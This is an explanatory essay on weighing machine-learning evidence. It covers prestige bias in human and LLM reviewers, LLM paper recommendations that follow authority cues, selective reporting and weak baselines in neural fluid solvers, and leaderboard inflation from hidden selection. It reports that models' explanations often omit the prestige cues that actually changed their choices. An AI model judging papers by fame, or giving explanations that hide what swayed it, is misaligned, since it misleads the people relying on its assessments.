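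In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit with GPT-4o Mini on ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. Showing the model an author's identity cut its rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. Papers from less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field.

Removing the names may not be enough, because the model initially identified who wrote six of the ten papers, and the team had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that models can also pick out who wrote an anonymised text from a short list of experts in the same area.

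Both audits used models that are now old. Zhao and colleagues tested five more recent ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 600 ICLR submissions. They told each model either nothing about the author or that the author was a little-known, mid-career or famous researcher. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when told the author was famous rather than little-known.

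That is a large effect for these models because they use a narrow part of the scale. Papers that people rated 2.7 on average received between 4.3 and 5.6 from the models, and papers that people rated 6.4 received between 5.7 and 6.5. The models scored strong papers only about a point higher than weak ones, and author fame raised scores by up to half that much. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report two average gaps, 0.32 and 0.18, for what appears to be the same set-up.

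They present the simulation as support for their findings about human reviewers, but the support is weak because a model may react differently to "over 100,000 citations" than a person does to a familiar name. The simulation is much better evidence of how a model judges a paper when given the author's details.

### Weighing venue, score and name

Venue is a reasonable way to decide which papers to read first, but a poor reason to exclude any. A rejected preprint with a well-tuned baseline and five seeds is better evidence than an accepted paper with neither. Acceptance rates can also mislead, because they depend on which submissions are counted. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which was 27% of all submissions but 39% of those that reached a decision.

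When a conference publishes its reviews, the comments are more useful than the scores. If a reviewer points out that the authors left a baseline on its default settings, readers can check this. A difference of less than half a point between two papers' average scores can come from one reviewer choosing the next score up, so it is best ignored.

The simplest protection against a halo effect is to record a paper's results and grade its methods before looking at who wrote it. Somebody else can remove the names, or a script can cut the top of the first page. A famous laboratory may well do more careful work, but the grade already includes any care visible in the paper. The names are still useful afterwards for checking whether papers are independent, because five papers that support a method are much weaker evidence if its inventors wrote four of them.

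An author's name may raise a paper's review score, and the score decides the venue. A reader who gives the paper credit for name, score and venue may therefore be counting one reputation three times. In a pooled analysis, it is safer to ignore all three.

Anyone using a language model to rate papers should remove the author names, institutions and venue first. To test the model for bias, they can have it rate ten of the papers twice, once with a famous author's name attached and once with an invented one, and compare the ratings.

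Reviewers can favor well-known authors, so a reader who has found only accepted papers by famous groups should search preprints and ICLR's public rejections for negative results from little-known teams before concluding that a method works.

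## Allowing for fame in which papers are read and cited

Reputation affects how many people read and cite a paper even after peer review. Readers who are short of time often sort search results by citation count and start at the top. But the count reflects how many later authors knew about a paper as well as how good it is, so these readers get a sample of the best-known work.

### The Matthew effect

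People can only cite papers they have come across. Each citation puts a paper in front of more readers, some of whom cite it too. This process is called *cumulative advantage*, or the *Matthew effect*. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the second name in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more. Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. The laureates had gained from this themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate it.

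Merton also suggested that a famous name makes a paper more visible, which matters because few people read any given paper. One survey found that about half of the reports in psychology's core journals were each read or skimmed by at most 1% of the psychologists surveyed within a couple of months. One laureate feared that nobody would read a student's paper if he left his name off it, and that the student would get too little credit if he put it on.

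A simple model shows how far luck alone can separate the citation counts of two equally good papers published on the same day. Each later author cites one of them, with a probability proportional to its existing citations plus one. The first author is equally likely to cite either paper, but the second is twice as likely to cite the paper that already has a citation. After two authors, citation counts of 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2 are equally likely. The same holds for any number of authors, so after 100 of them, the first paper is equally likely to have any number of citations from 0 to 100. About half the time, one paper has at least three times as many as the other. If every author tossed a fair coin instead, the chance of so large a gap would be less than one in a million.

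Real authors also care about quality, so the true effect of fame is weaker. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, measured part of it using papers that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The appointment could not change the papers' content, so any extra citations should come from the author's new status. Grant, in *The HHMI Bump*, puts the gain at 12%, based on more than 3,600 papers and as many controls. The gain was brief, and it was larger where readers had more reason to be unsure of a paper's quality, such as in new research areas and lower-profile journals. Much of machine learning is new and appears first as preprints, so status may matter more there, though the study covered only the life sciences.

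### Papers shared on social media

Machine learning papers get some of their early attention from social media. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two popular accounts on X (formerly Twitter), run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly share new preprints. They collected over 8,000 papers that the accounts shared between December 2018 and October 2023, and matched most of them with papers from the same venue and year that had similar topics, numbers of authors and author prominence.

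Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their controls, and papers shared by Komatsuzaki had a median of 31, compared with 12. Weissburg and colleagues describe the shared papers' medians as two to three times those of the controls, but the ratio for AK is only 1.7.

The accounts could not have been reacting to citations, because they shared half of the papers within a day of their appearing on arXiv and 95% within a week. But they may have been good at spotting papers that people would cite, and matching can't rule this out. The matching used broad bands for the authors' prominence, and the topics were sometimes only loosely similar. One shared paper, on how language models memorise their training text, was matched with a control paper on the value of artificially altered training examples. Interest in language models was growing quickly, so the shared paper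 might have drawn more citations than its control even if no account had posted it.

To check that the groups were of equal quality, Weissburg and colleagues compared review scores and found no significant difference. However, they had scores for only 939 of the 7,222 pairs, and Tran and colleagues found that reviewers' scores at ICLR are only weakly related to citations. Two papers with equal scores can therefore have very different chances of becoming popular.

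The same weakness affects their causal estimate. Before correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the more-cited half. Weissburg and colleagues then subtracted the difference in review scores, as Elazar and colleagues had subtracted the difference in citations in their study of preprints. The effect shrank but remained significant. This correction accounts only for the kinds of quality that reviewers reward, not for others such as timeliness.

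Randomised trials could settle whether tweeting about a paper increases its citations. Weissburg and colleagues cite two trials from other fields that found no significant effect, but the accounts in their own study have many more followers than those in earlier research. The owner of such an account could run a trial by listing the papers worth sharing each day and posting a random half of them.

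Following both accounts gives a narrow view of the field, because AK shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared and both mostly shared work from American institutions.

### Which papers AI tools choose

AI models learn from text that mentions famous papers more often than obscure ones, so they may also recommend famous papers more often. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a 2026 audit of invented references, the real papers that models cited had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. Human authors also favor famous papers, so it is fairer to compare models' citations with theirs. Liu and colleagues did this by having models fill gaps in published papers. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose for the same type of citation. The gap was much smaller for critical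 citations, where some models chose less-cited papers than the human authors did.

Models may face a trade-off between citing less famous papers and avoiding invented references. In the 2026 audit, the two models that invented the most references also cited the least famous papers. A model that cites only papers it can recall reliably will make fewer mistakes, but those papers are mostly famous.

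AI tools that search the web may behave differently. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) examined what people read on arXiv before and after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing began to open newer and less-cited papers, and 26% more books. Authors who started using AI to write also cited work that was slightly newer and no more famous than before. Both findings are observational, and the chatbot may have attracted a different kind of user to Bing. The sample of authors also left out core AI fields.

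### Changing only a paper's prestige

The cleanest test of AI recommendations keeps each paper's content the same and changes its prestige. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models 250 research questions in computer science. For each question, a model saw ten papers and recommended one. It saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and citation count, along with the authors' names, affiliations and h-indices. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

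The team ran each question with the papers' real details, with the details of prestigious and obscure papers swapped, and with inflated details for mid-ranking papers. Of the 17,898 usable recommendations, those for the swapped version differed from the original 39.2% of the time, and those for the inflated version differed 21.7%.

Some of these changes were probably unrelated to prestige. The models ran on their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, and Jinadu and colleagues don't report how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt twice. But if randomness affected both versions equally, it can't account for more than 21.7 points, the total change in the inflated version, which leaves at least 17.5 points due to the swap.

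Another of their results gives a similar figure. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates. They received 52.1% of the recommendations with their real details and 32.5% with the details of obscure papers. Randomness would not shift the average like this, so prestige probably decided at least one recommendation in five.

The direction of the individual changes is harder to interpret. In the inflated version, 68.2% of the changes went to a paper with a higher prestige score, but mid-ranking papers' share of recommendations rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%. In the swapped version, only 40.9% of the changes went to a paper with a higher score, which Jinadu and colleagues attribute to the swap scrambling the whole list. The fall in recommendations for the prestigious papers is clearer evidence that models follow prestige.

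The prestige score comes from a pilot in which three small models chose among ten entries with identical titles and abstracts but different details. Venue had the largest weight (0.35), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19), the citation count (0.14) and affiliation (0.03). Together, these details predicted the models' choices only weakly. Affiliation may matter more when a model has less information about the authors, as in the audits of AI reviewers.

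The three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed 22% to 27% of their recommendations after the swap. The five small open-weight models changed 33% to 63%. Jinadu and colleagues also told the models to ignore prestige.

| Instruction | Explanations that mentioned prestige | Recommendations changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
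| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction reduced mentions of prestige by about three quarters, but it reduced changed recommendations by only 29%. A model's explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether prestige affected its choice.

The strong instruction probably worked better than the 29% suggests, because an instruction to ignore prestige can't remove random changes. The change rate in the inflated version, a rough ceiling on randomness, stayed at about 21% to 22%. The excess above that rate fell by more than half, from about 22 points to 10.

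The mild instruction to ignore fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts seemed to backfire on the commercial models. Their change rates rose by 2 to 5 points, though the rise was significant only when the team pooled the three models. The instruction did not mention venue, the detail with the largest weight in the pilot.

Author names can also affect which papers a model picks. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) gave real references invented male or female author names and asked four models to pick the most relevant. When the list had more names of one gender, GPT-4o favoured papers with male names. When the numbers were equal, none of the models showed a significant preference.

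### Concentration when prestige is hidden

Language models still favour some papers heavily when they can't see any sign of prestige. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts, invented the authors, shuffled the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short texts, citing at most ten papers from a random set of 30 for each.

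The 12 most-cited papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of citations, depending on the model. If the models chose at random, the top 12 would receive 15.6%, which is more than a tenth because some papers would be cited more often by chance. Each paper appeared about 30 times, yet every model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited.

The models also largely agreed on which papers to cite, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences, or 0.71 after correction for noise. Asking several models therefore helps only to a limited extent, and an equal mixture of all eleven removed only 28% of the excess concentration.

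The preferences came mainly from the content of the abstracts. When the team had models reword the titles and abstracts without changing the meaning, GPT-5 mini still favoured almost exactly the same papers. As a group, the models tended to favour core methods and theory over applications.

Eight experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their pooled choices were about as concentrated as random choices. The 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random choices on those tasks and 24.5% to 31.9% for the models. The experts only picked papers, while the models also wrote reviews, but the models' choices were just as concentrated when they only had to pick.

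This doesn't show that the experts chose better. One person did 41 of the 53 tasks, and the experts' choices in one half of the tasks did not predict those in the other. Experts with firm views on which papers matter should favour some repeatedly. The main expert may have chosen carelessly, or varied the choices on purpose after seeing the same abstracts about ten times. The experiment is good evidence that models share a preference, but only weak evidence that it is wrong.

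In trial runs without the ten-citation limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were no more concentrated than chance. None of these experiments tested whether models pass over negative results, the question that matters most to someone judging a claim.

### Screening and sampling

The simplest countermeasure is to hide names, venues and citation counts while deciding which papers to include. Most databases can export results as a spreadsheet, so a reviewer can copy the titles and abstracts to a new sheet with an ID number for each paper, shuffle the rows, and restore the other columns after deciding. The evidence for this is indirect, from the experiments showing that prestige changes how peer reviewers and AI models judge the same paper. Experts will still recognise famous papers, so it helps to have a second screener from a neighbouring field.

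Hiding citation details doesn't help if the reviewer has time to read only the top of a list sorted by citations. It is better to read some of the best-known papers and a random sample of the rest. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* gives some support for this. In this 2025 simulation, language models played authors choosing references, and random recommendations reduced the concentration on highly cited papers more than hiding citation details did.

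Suppose a search finds 200 relevant papers and a reader has time for 40, so they read the 20 most cited and a random 20 of the other 180. The most cited papers report an average gain of 2 points and the random ones 0.8. A plain average of the 40 papers is 1.4 points, but the 20 random papers represent 180, so the correct estimate is (20 × 2 + 180 × 0.8) / 200, or 0.92 points. If gains vary between papers with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 1.3. The estimate still needs correcting for unpublished papers.

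This approach works whether famous papers are better or just better known, because the random sample represents the rest of the literature. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the reader should rank papers within each year to keep the "little-cited" group from consisting largely of new papers.

### Asking a model and reading the papers

Before a model screens or rates papers, the reader should remove the prestige details, leaving only the title and abstract. If the tool doesn't allow this, a strong instruction to ignore prestige helps, but it removes only part of the effect. The reader should also assemble the list of papers separately, because a tool that does its own searching may drop obscure papers before the model screens them.

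The model should judge each paper against the inclusion rules, with no limit on how many it can accept, because asking for "the ten best papers" forces the kind of choice that produced the concentration in the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues. Running the same prompt twice on about 20 papers shows how much the answers vary by chance.

The reader should record the same items from each chosen paper, such as the datasets, the baselines and their tuning, the number of runs, and the gain on each dataset. If an item is missing, the reader should write "not stated" rather than guess from how careful the paper seems.

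Judging papers on fixed items keeps the quality of the writing from counting for or against them. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among manuscripts written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Their method of detecting AI use is imperfect, but anyone can now produce polished text easily, so polish is a weaker sign of good work.

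The recorded items also help explain any gap between famous and obscure papers. In the example above, the famous papers reported gains that were 1.2 points larger. If they also used better-tuned baselines and more runs, their results deserve more weight. If the two groups were equally careful, the famous papers may have become famous partly because their gains were large, and the lower average is a better guide to the method's usual gain.

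## Spotting selective reporting inside a paper

A list of each paper's datasets, baselines and runs shows what its authors reported. It is harder to work out what they left out or played down. Few authors set out to mislead, but they make many small choices about tuning, datasets and metrics, often after seeing the scores, and tend to keep the ones that make their method look better. Many of these choices leave traces in the paper or its code.

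### Forms of selective reporting

Authors often tune the new method carefully and run the baseline on its default settings. If the scores of two equally good methods vary between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point, a method that gets 20 tries will seem to beat one that gets a single try by about 1.9 points. Two signs of this are a search over settings described only for the authors' own method, and a baseline that scores lower than it does in other papers on the same benchmark. Mai and colleagues rated the baselines as a high risk in 12% of the routing comparisons they reviewed, mostly because the new method had a larger budget, more models to choose from or more tuning.

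Authors can also drop datasets or seeds. If a worthless method's measured gains on ten datasets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, leaving out the four worst results gives an average gain of about 0.6 points on the other six. Typical signs are tasks missing from a standard set, or tables in the same paper that cover different datasets or different numbers of seeds. Mai and colleagues found that 184 of 2,184 papers with an experimental comparison showed results for selected settings only.

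Choosing a favourable benchmark has the same effect. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for two neural networks that solve physics equations, the Fourier neural operator and U-Net. The Fourier neural operator won on every task in one benchmark suite, on 43% of tasks in a second and on 20% in a third, so an author could make either network look better by choosing the suite.

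Another form is switching the main measure, so that a paper about one goal emphasizes progress on another. The clearest sign is an introduction that promises a benefit, such as less computation, that is missing from the results. Mai and colleagues found 397 papers that omitted efficiency results for methods that add computation or are said to save it. Unusual units are also worth checking. Some papers on equation solvers emphasize a coarser grid or fewer steps instead of less time, but each step may take longer when it includes a neural network.

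Presenting a hypothesis as a prediction when it was formed after seeing the results (HARKing) is the hardest form of selective reporting to detect, because it reads the same as an honest prediction. It is more likely when the hypothesis is oddly narrow, such as "our method helps on long documents with few labels", or when the reasoning behind it applies equally to datasets where the method lost. An earlier preprint that gives a different aim is stronger evidence. Looking for patterns in the results is a good way to get ideas, but the same data can't test them, so readers can treat such a claim as untested until somebody tries it on new datasets.

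Some authors put a weak comparison in the abstract and a strong one deeper in the paper. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found this in three papers. This is the easiest form of selective reporting to catch, because both comparisons are in the paper.

McGreivy and Hakim reviewed neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow. They also reran some of the experiments with better baselines, which can expose problems that a paper's text doesn't show.

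### Solving fluid equations

The equations of fluid flow relate how quickly a quantity such as velocity changes over time to how it varies from place to place. They are *partial differential equations* (PDEs), and most PDEs can't be solved with an exact formula. A standard solver divides space into a grid and time into short steps, then repeatedly calculates each cell's next value from the current values. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

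Machine learning researchers typically run a standard solver many times and train a neural network on its results. The network then predicts the flow directly, usually faster and less accurately than the solver.

McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for comparing a network fairly with a standard solver. The comparison should be at equal accuracy or equal running time, since anyone can speed up a standard solver by using a coarser grid. The solver should also use an efficient method, because some standard methods are orders of magnitude faster than others and the best choice depends on the equation.

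The Fourier neural operator is the most cited solver in McGreivy and Hakim's review. Its inventors broke the first rule when they described it as up to three orders of magnitude faster than traditional solvers. They timed the standard solver on a 256 × 256 grid, where it took 2.2 seconds and the network took 0.005, although they had trained the network on data reduced to 64 × 64. When McGreivy and Hakim used an efficient solver at equal accuracy, the network was 7 times faster, and even then the network ran on a graphics chip and the solver on a laptop's main processor.

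### One comparison at unequal and equal accuracy

Here is an invented example of how the first rule changes a result. If a two-dimensional grid has half as many cells in each direction, it has a quarter as many cells in total and the time steps can be twice as long, so the solver does an eighth of the work. For a typical solver, the error becomes four times as large.

| Solver | Grid | Time per solution | Error |
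|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 256 × 256 | 10 s | 0.1% |
| Standard | 128 × 128 | 1.25 s | 0.4% |
| Standard | 64 × 64 | 0.16 s | 1.6% |
| Neural network | – | 0.05 s | 2% |

The network is 200 times faster than the standard solver on the finest grid (10 / 0.05). But on the 64 × 64 grid, the solver takes only about three times as long as the network and is still more accurate. On a 57 × 57 grid, the solver would have an error of 2% and take about 0.11 seconds, so at equal accuracy the network is 2.2 times faster.

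Applying the second rule can reverse the result. If a more suitable standard method reached 2% error in 0.011 seconds, a tenth of the time, the network would take about 4.5 times as long as that method.

Neither comparison includes the time spent building the network. Suppose generating 1,000 training solutions on the finest grid took 10,000 seconds, and training took another 5,000. If each use saves 0.06 seconds (0.11 − 0.05), the network has to produce 250,000 solutions before it saves any time overall. With the unfair comparison, each use would seem to save almost 10 seconds, and the network would seem to break even after about 1,500 solutions. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting this break-even number but do not require it for a comparison to count as fair.

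### What McGreivy and Hakim found

They looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a stand-in for speed, with a standard method. They found 82. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. In 25 of these the standard method was inefficient, and the other 35 broke only the equal-accuracy rule. Two more papers were doubtful and 14 were fair. McGreivy and Hakim didn't count a baseline as weak when they were unsure, so the true number could be higher.

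None of the 14 papers with fair comparisons claimed a speedup of more than about five times, while papers with weak baselines claimed speedups of up to a million times. Nine of the ten most cited papers used a weak baseline.

A network that was compared with a weak baseline may still be faster than a strong one, so McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to rerun the comparisons from ten papers. The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of them.

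| Problem and neural solver | Original result | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2D fluid flow, Fourier neural operator | 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| 2D fluid flow, Google's learned solver | 80× faster | Slightly slower |
| 1D advection, DeepONet | 24× faster | 10× slower |
| 1D Burgers' equation, physics-informed DeepONet | 1,000× faster | 10× slower |
| 1D Burgers' equation, learned discretisation | 4–8× fewer unknowns | 2–4× fewer unknowns |
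| 2D Poisson equation, neural solver | 12× faster | 35–500× slower |

They mainly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes. Standard methods are especially fast on such problems, so the seven losses out of ten shouldn't be generalized to all 76 papers, let alone to industrial simulations.

Many of the weak baselines were probably mistakes. McGreivy and Hakim found that even experienced researchers can struggle to predict which standard method will be fastest. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) adds that many papers on machine learning for fluids come from outside the field, so their authors may not know the best method. But mistakes alone should sometimes favour the standard solver. The 76 wins against four losses suggest that authors looked harder for problems in comparisons they lost.

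### Positive abstracts

McGreivy and Hakim examined 400 papers that cite the paper on Google's learned solver to see how often authors mention negative results. Of the 232 abstracts that described experimental results as good or bad, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones.

The almost entirely positive abstracts fit with selective reporting but are weak evidence for it. Authors use abstracts to advertise, and inventors usually keep working on a method until it beats something, so the abstracts could be this positive even if every paper also described its failures. Mai and colleagues found that 47.5% of the routing papers described at least one outcome that was mixed or worse than the baseline. The two fields differ, but a reader who stops at the abstract probably misses many of the unfavorable results that authors report.

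### A natural experiment on speed

McGreivy and Hakim wanted to compare authors whose method was faster than a standard solver with authors who knew theirs was slower. For the second group, they collected 60 papers that used *physics-informed neural networks* (PINNs) on fluid equations, and compared them with the 76 papers that claimed a faster method. A PINN learns the solution by adjusting itself until it satisfies the equation. This usually takes hours or days, whereas a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes.

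| Papers that compare speed with a standard solver | Authors claim to win (76 papers) | Authors believe they lose (60 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| In the abstract | 61 (80%) | 5 (8%) |
| Anywhere in the paper | 76 (100%) | 7 (12%) |

McGreivy and Hakim conclude that authors almost always highlight a positive result and rarely report a negative one. Part of the gap between these rates comes from how they chose the papers. The first group included only papers that compared speed, so its reporting rate was bound to be 100%, while the PINN papers did not have to meet this condition. Among papers that compared speed, authors put the comparison in the abstract in 61 of 76 cases (80%) when their method was faster and in 5 of 7 (71%) when it was slower, which is not clearly different.

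The evidence therefore depends on how many papers described fast solvers without comparing their speed, and the review excluded those papers. McGreivy and Hakim listed 358 candidate papers, of which 82 met their criteria. If the other 276 all described fast solvers without mentioning speed, the 80% would fall to 17% (61 of 352). Even under that extreme assumption, the rate would be twice that of the PINN papers, though chance could produce a gap that small. The list is not a complete count of such papers, however, because McGreivy and Hakim added only papers that seemed likely to meet their criteria.

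The PINN authors may also have had an innocent reason for leaving speed out. McGreivy and Hakim assumed, without asking them, that they knew their method was slow, because this is common knowledge in the field. But people often don't write down what they think everyone knows. Either way, a newcomer who read all 60 papers would find the comparison in only seven, so the experiment is good evidence that the published record misleads readers and weaker evidence about why.

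McGreivy's experience suggests that failures also go unpublished. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (McGreivy, 2025), he describes trying a PINN on a simple equation that was not in the original paper. The results looked nothing like the exact solution until he had tuned the network extensively, and on slightly harder equations tuning did not help. A friend at another university had also failed. McGreivy presented the failures only as a poster at an obscure conference, and it took two years for anyone to publish a paper on the method's failures. That paper now has more than a thousand citations, so the same problems had probably affected many other researchers.

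### How far the findings extend

McGreivy and Hakim name three main limitations. Their review covered only one subfield, they have evidence of reporting biases but not proof, and they partly estimated what the results would look like with strong baselines and full reporting. Their search also ended on 1 April 2023, so the 79% figure doesn't directly cover more recent solvers. Huang and colleagues still use it in their October 2026 review and call it the most direct evidence available, which suggests nobody has repeated the count.

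The 79% is also much higher than the 12% of routing papers that Mai and colleagues rated as high risk for their baselines. Routing researchers may make fairer comparisons, since their baselines are usually other neural networks that they understand well. But Mai and colleagues judged the baselines from the papers' text, whereas McGreivy and Hakim knew the rival methods and ran some of them. Part of the difference may be that weak baselines are hard to recognise without that expertise.

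The scoring involved judgement, and McGreivy and Hakim were also critics of the field. To check their ratings, they emailed each paper's authors and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Authors agreed with the ratings in seven replies, disagreed in six and gave more information in two. McGreivy and Hakim then changed six entries in their main table and one in the table of reproductions.

Other researchers have supported the central finding. The team behind Google's learned solver later tested a stronger baseline, which beat a similar neural solver. According to McGreivy, Stephan Hoyer, who led that work, called the review "a nice summary of why I moved on" from the subject to weather and climate.

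In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024) accepted that fair comparison is difficult but called the research direction promising and asked for harder benchmark problems. He has also argued that machine learning may do better on complex industrial problems. He has a stake in this, because he co-founded a company that sells such simulations and is an author of one of the ten solvers that McGreivy and Hakim retested. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) also blame weak baselines and reporting bias on the lack of standard benchmarks.

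Later tests partly support Brandstetter's argument. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) calculated the break-even number for eight neural solvers, comparing each with a standard solver that had the same error. On three simple problems, the neural solvers typically had to produce hundreds of thousands of solutions to break even, and some never did. On flows past several obstacles, a few thousand were usually enough. Standard solvers could not gain much speed from a coarser grid on those flows, because their error rose sharply even when the coarser grid made them only 10% faster.

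The networks' errors grew as the problems became harder, so a low break-even number does not mean that a network is accurate enough to use. Zhang and colleagues also did not count the pretraining of the four models that had already learned from other physics data, on the grounds that many users share it.

In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) ignored the computation needed for training, which favours the networks. In all three of their problems, the networks were faster than the standard solvers at low to moderate accuracy but slower at high accuracy. For flow through porous rock, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 8,000 examples cut the network's error only from 0.92% to 0.49%, whereas the standard solver could reach much smaller errors with a finer grid.

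A neural solver can therefore beat even a strong baseline on hard problems when a user needs many rough answers, but the original speedups are still a poor guide to how much time it will save. Huang and colleagues calculate that in the main application in the Fourier neural operator paper, a 440-fold speedup per solution shrinks to about 1.5-fold once the time needed for the data and training is included.

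### Variation across repeated runs

Comparing methods at unequal accuracy and against weak baselines can create apparent gains of a hundredfold. Most machine learning papers report much smaller gains, and for those the spread between repeated runs matters more.

Mai and colleagues found that only 25% of the 2,184 routing papers with an experimental comparison reported repeated runs, seeds or intervals for their main comparisons. Most of those papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the figure describes current practice in that field. They also rated 51% of the papers as low risk overall, but repeated runs did not count towards that rating, so a low-risk paper could rest on a single run.

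When a paper doesn't report how much results vary between seeds, readers can often estimate this from another paper that used the same benchmark and a similar model. Suppose that other paper reports a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1 points. A single-run gain of 1.5 points is 1.3 standard deviations above zero, and if the two methods were equally good, a gain at least that large would occur about 9% of the time.

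When authors give a number after a "±" sign, the reader should check whether it is the standard deviation or the standard error, which is half as large for four seeds. The reader can also check that the main number is the average across runs, not the best run.

### Comparing the abstract, tables, appendix and code

The quickest way to find selective reporting is to follow the paper's main claim from the abstract to the code. The reader first copies the claim and notes the baseline, the size of the gain, the test and the measure. For example, "up to 1,000 times faster than traditional solvers" gives the measure and the size of the best case, but not the specific solver, the problem or the accuracy.

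The reader then finds the numbers behind the claim in the tables. The two methods should have similar accuracy if the claim is about speed or cost, and similar budgets if it is about accuracy. The reader can also list every dataset and measure in the description of the experiments and check which ones appear in the results. An average over all the datasets is more informative than the results in bold type. The baseline's scores should be close to those in its own paper or in later papers that tested it.

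The appendix often explains how the authors tuned each method and includes the less flattering results. Searching for "default", "following prior work" and "additional results" is a fast way to find both. If the appendix includes a stronger baseline than the one in the abstract, the reader should recalculate the gain against it.

Code can reveal experiments that the authors ran but did not report. Configuration files may list extra datasets, more seeds, or 50 settings for the new method and one for the baseline. Extra files may be left over from another project, so they are a reason to ask the authors, not proof of a hidden result. Only 43% of the routing papers linked to code or a working system. Earlier preprint versions may also show signs of selective reporting, such as a dataset that later disappears or a different main measure.

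A paper alone can't show whether its baseline was the best one available. Someone who works on the standard methods can often say in a few minutes which one they would use, and the most reliable test is to run that method on one of the paper's problems. Rerunning a published method can give worse or better results than reported. Huang and colleagues found errors 1.8 to 40 times larger than reported when they reran one neural solver on its harder cases, but their own version of the Fourier neural operator did better on a standard problem than in the original paper.

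The reader should record the reported gain, the recalculated gain and the reason they differ. If no fair comparison is possible, the entry should be "no fair baseline". A full check takes time, so with a large set of papers it makes sense to start with the largest reported gains. These gains affect an average most, and in the fluid review they usually came from weak baselines.

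## Judging leaderboard scores when other attempts are hidden

A leaderboard's operators choose the test and score every model in the same way, which leaves developers fewer choices. But developers still choose what to submit. Hidden selection, which means publishing only the best of several private attempts, can make a score too high, and readers cannot detect this from the leaderboard.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

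Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model. Each score differs from the true value by a random error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. A single version has a 97.72% chance of scoring less than two standard errors above its true value. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 27 versions do so is 0.9772^27, or about 54%. The developer therefore has a 46% chance of getting at least one score more than two standard errors too high. On average, the best of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors too high.

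Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so the errors in their scores are correlated. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, divide each score's error into a part shared by all versions and a part specific to one version. If any two versions' scores have correlation ρ, the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance. The shared part moves every score equally, so picking the best version inflates the score only through the version-specific parts, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) standard errors. With 27 versions and a correlation of 0.56, the best score is therefore 2.0 × √0.44, or about 1.3, standard errors too high.

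| Equally good versions tried | Independent scores | Correlation 0.56 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.02 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 0.79 |

Each number is how far the best score exceeds the true value on average, in standard errors. This excess grows slowly with the number of versions, and the correlation between their scores often matters more. A developer that tries 100 very similar versions gains less from luck than one that tries five independent ones.

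### Chatbot Arena and the 27 private versions

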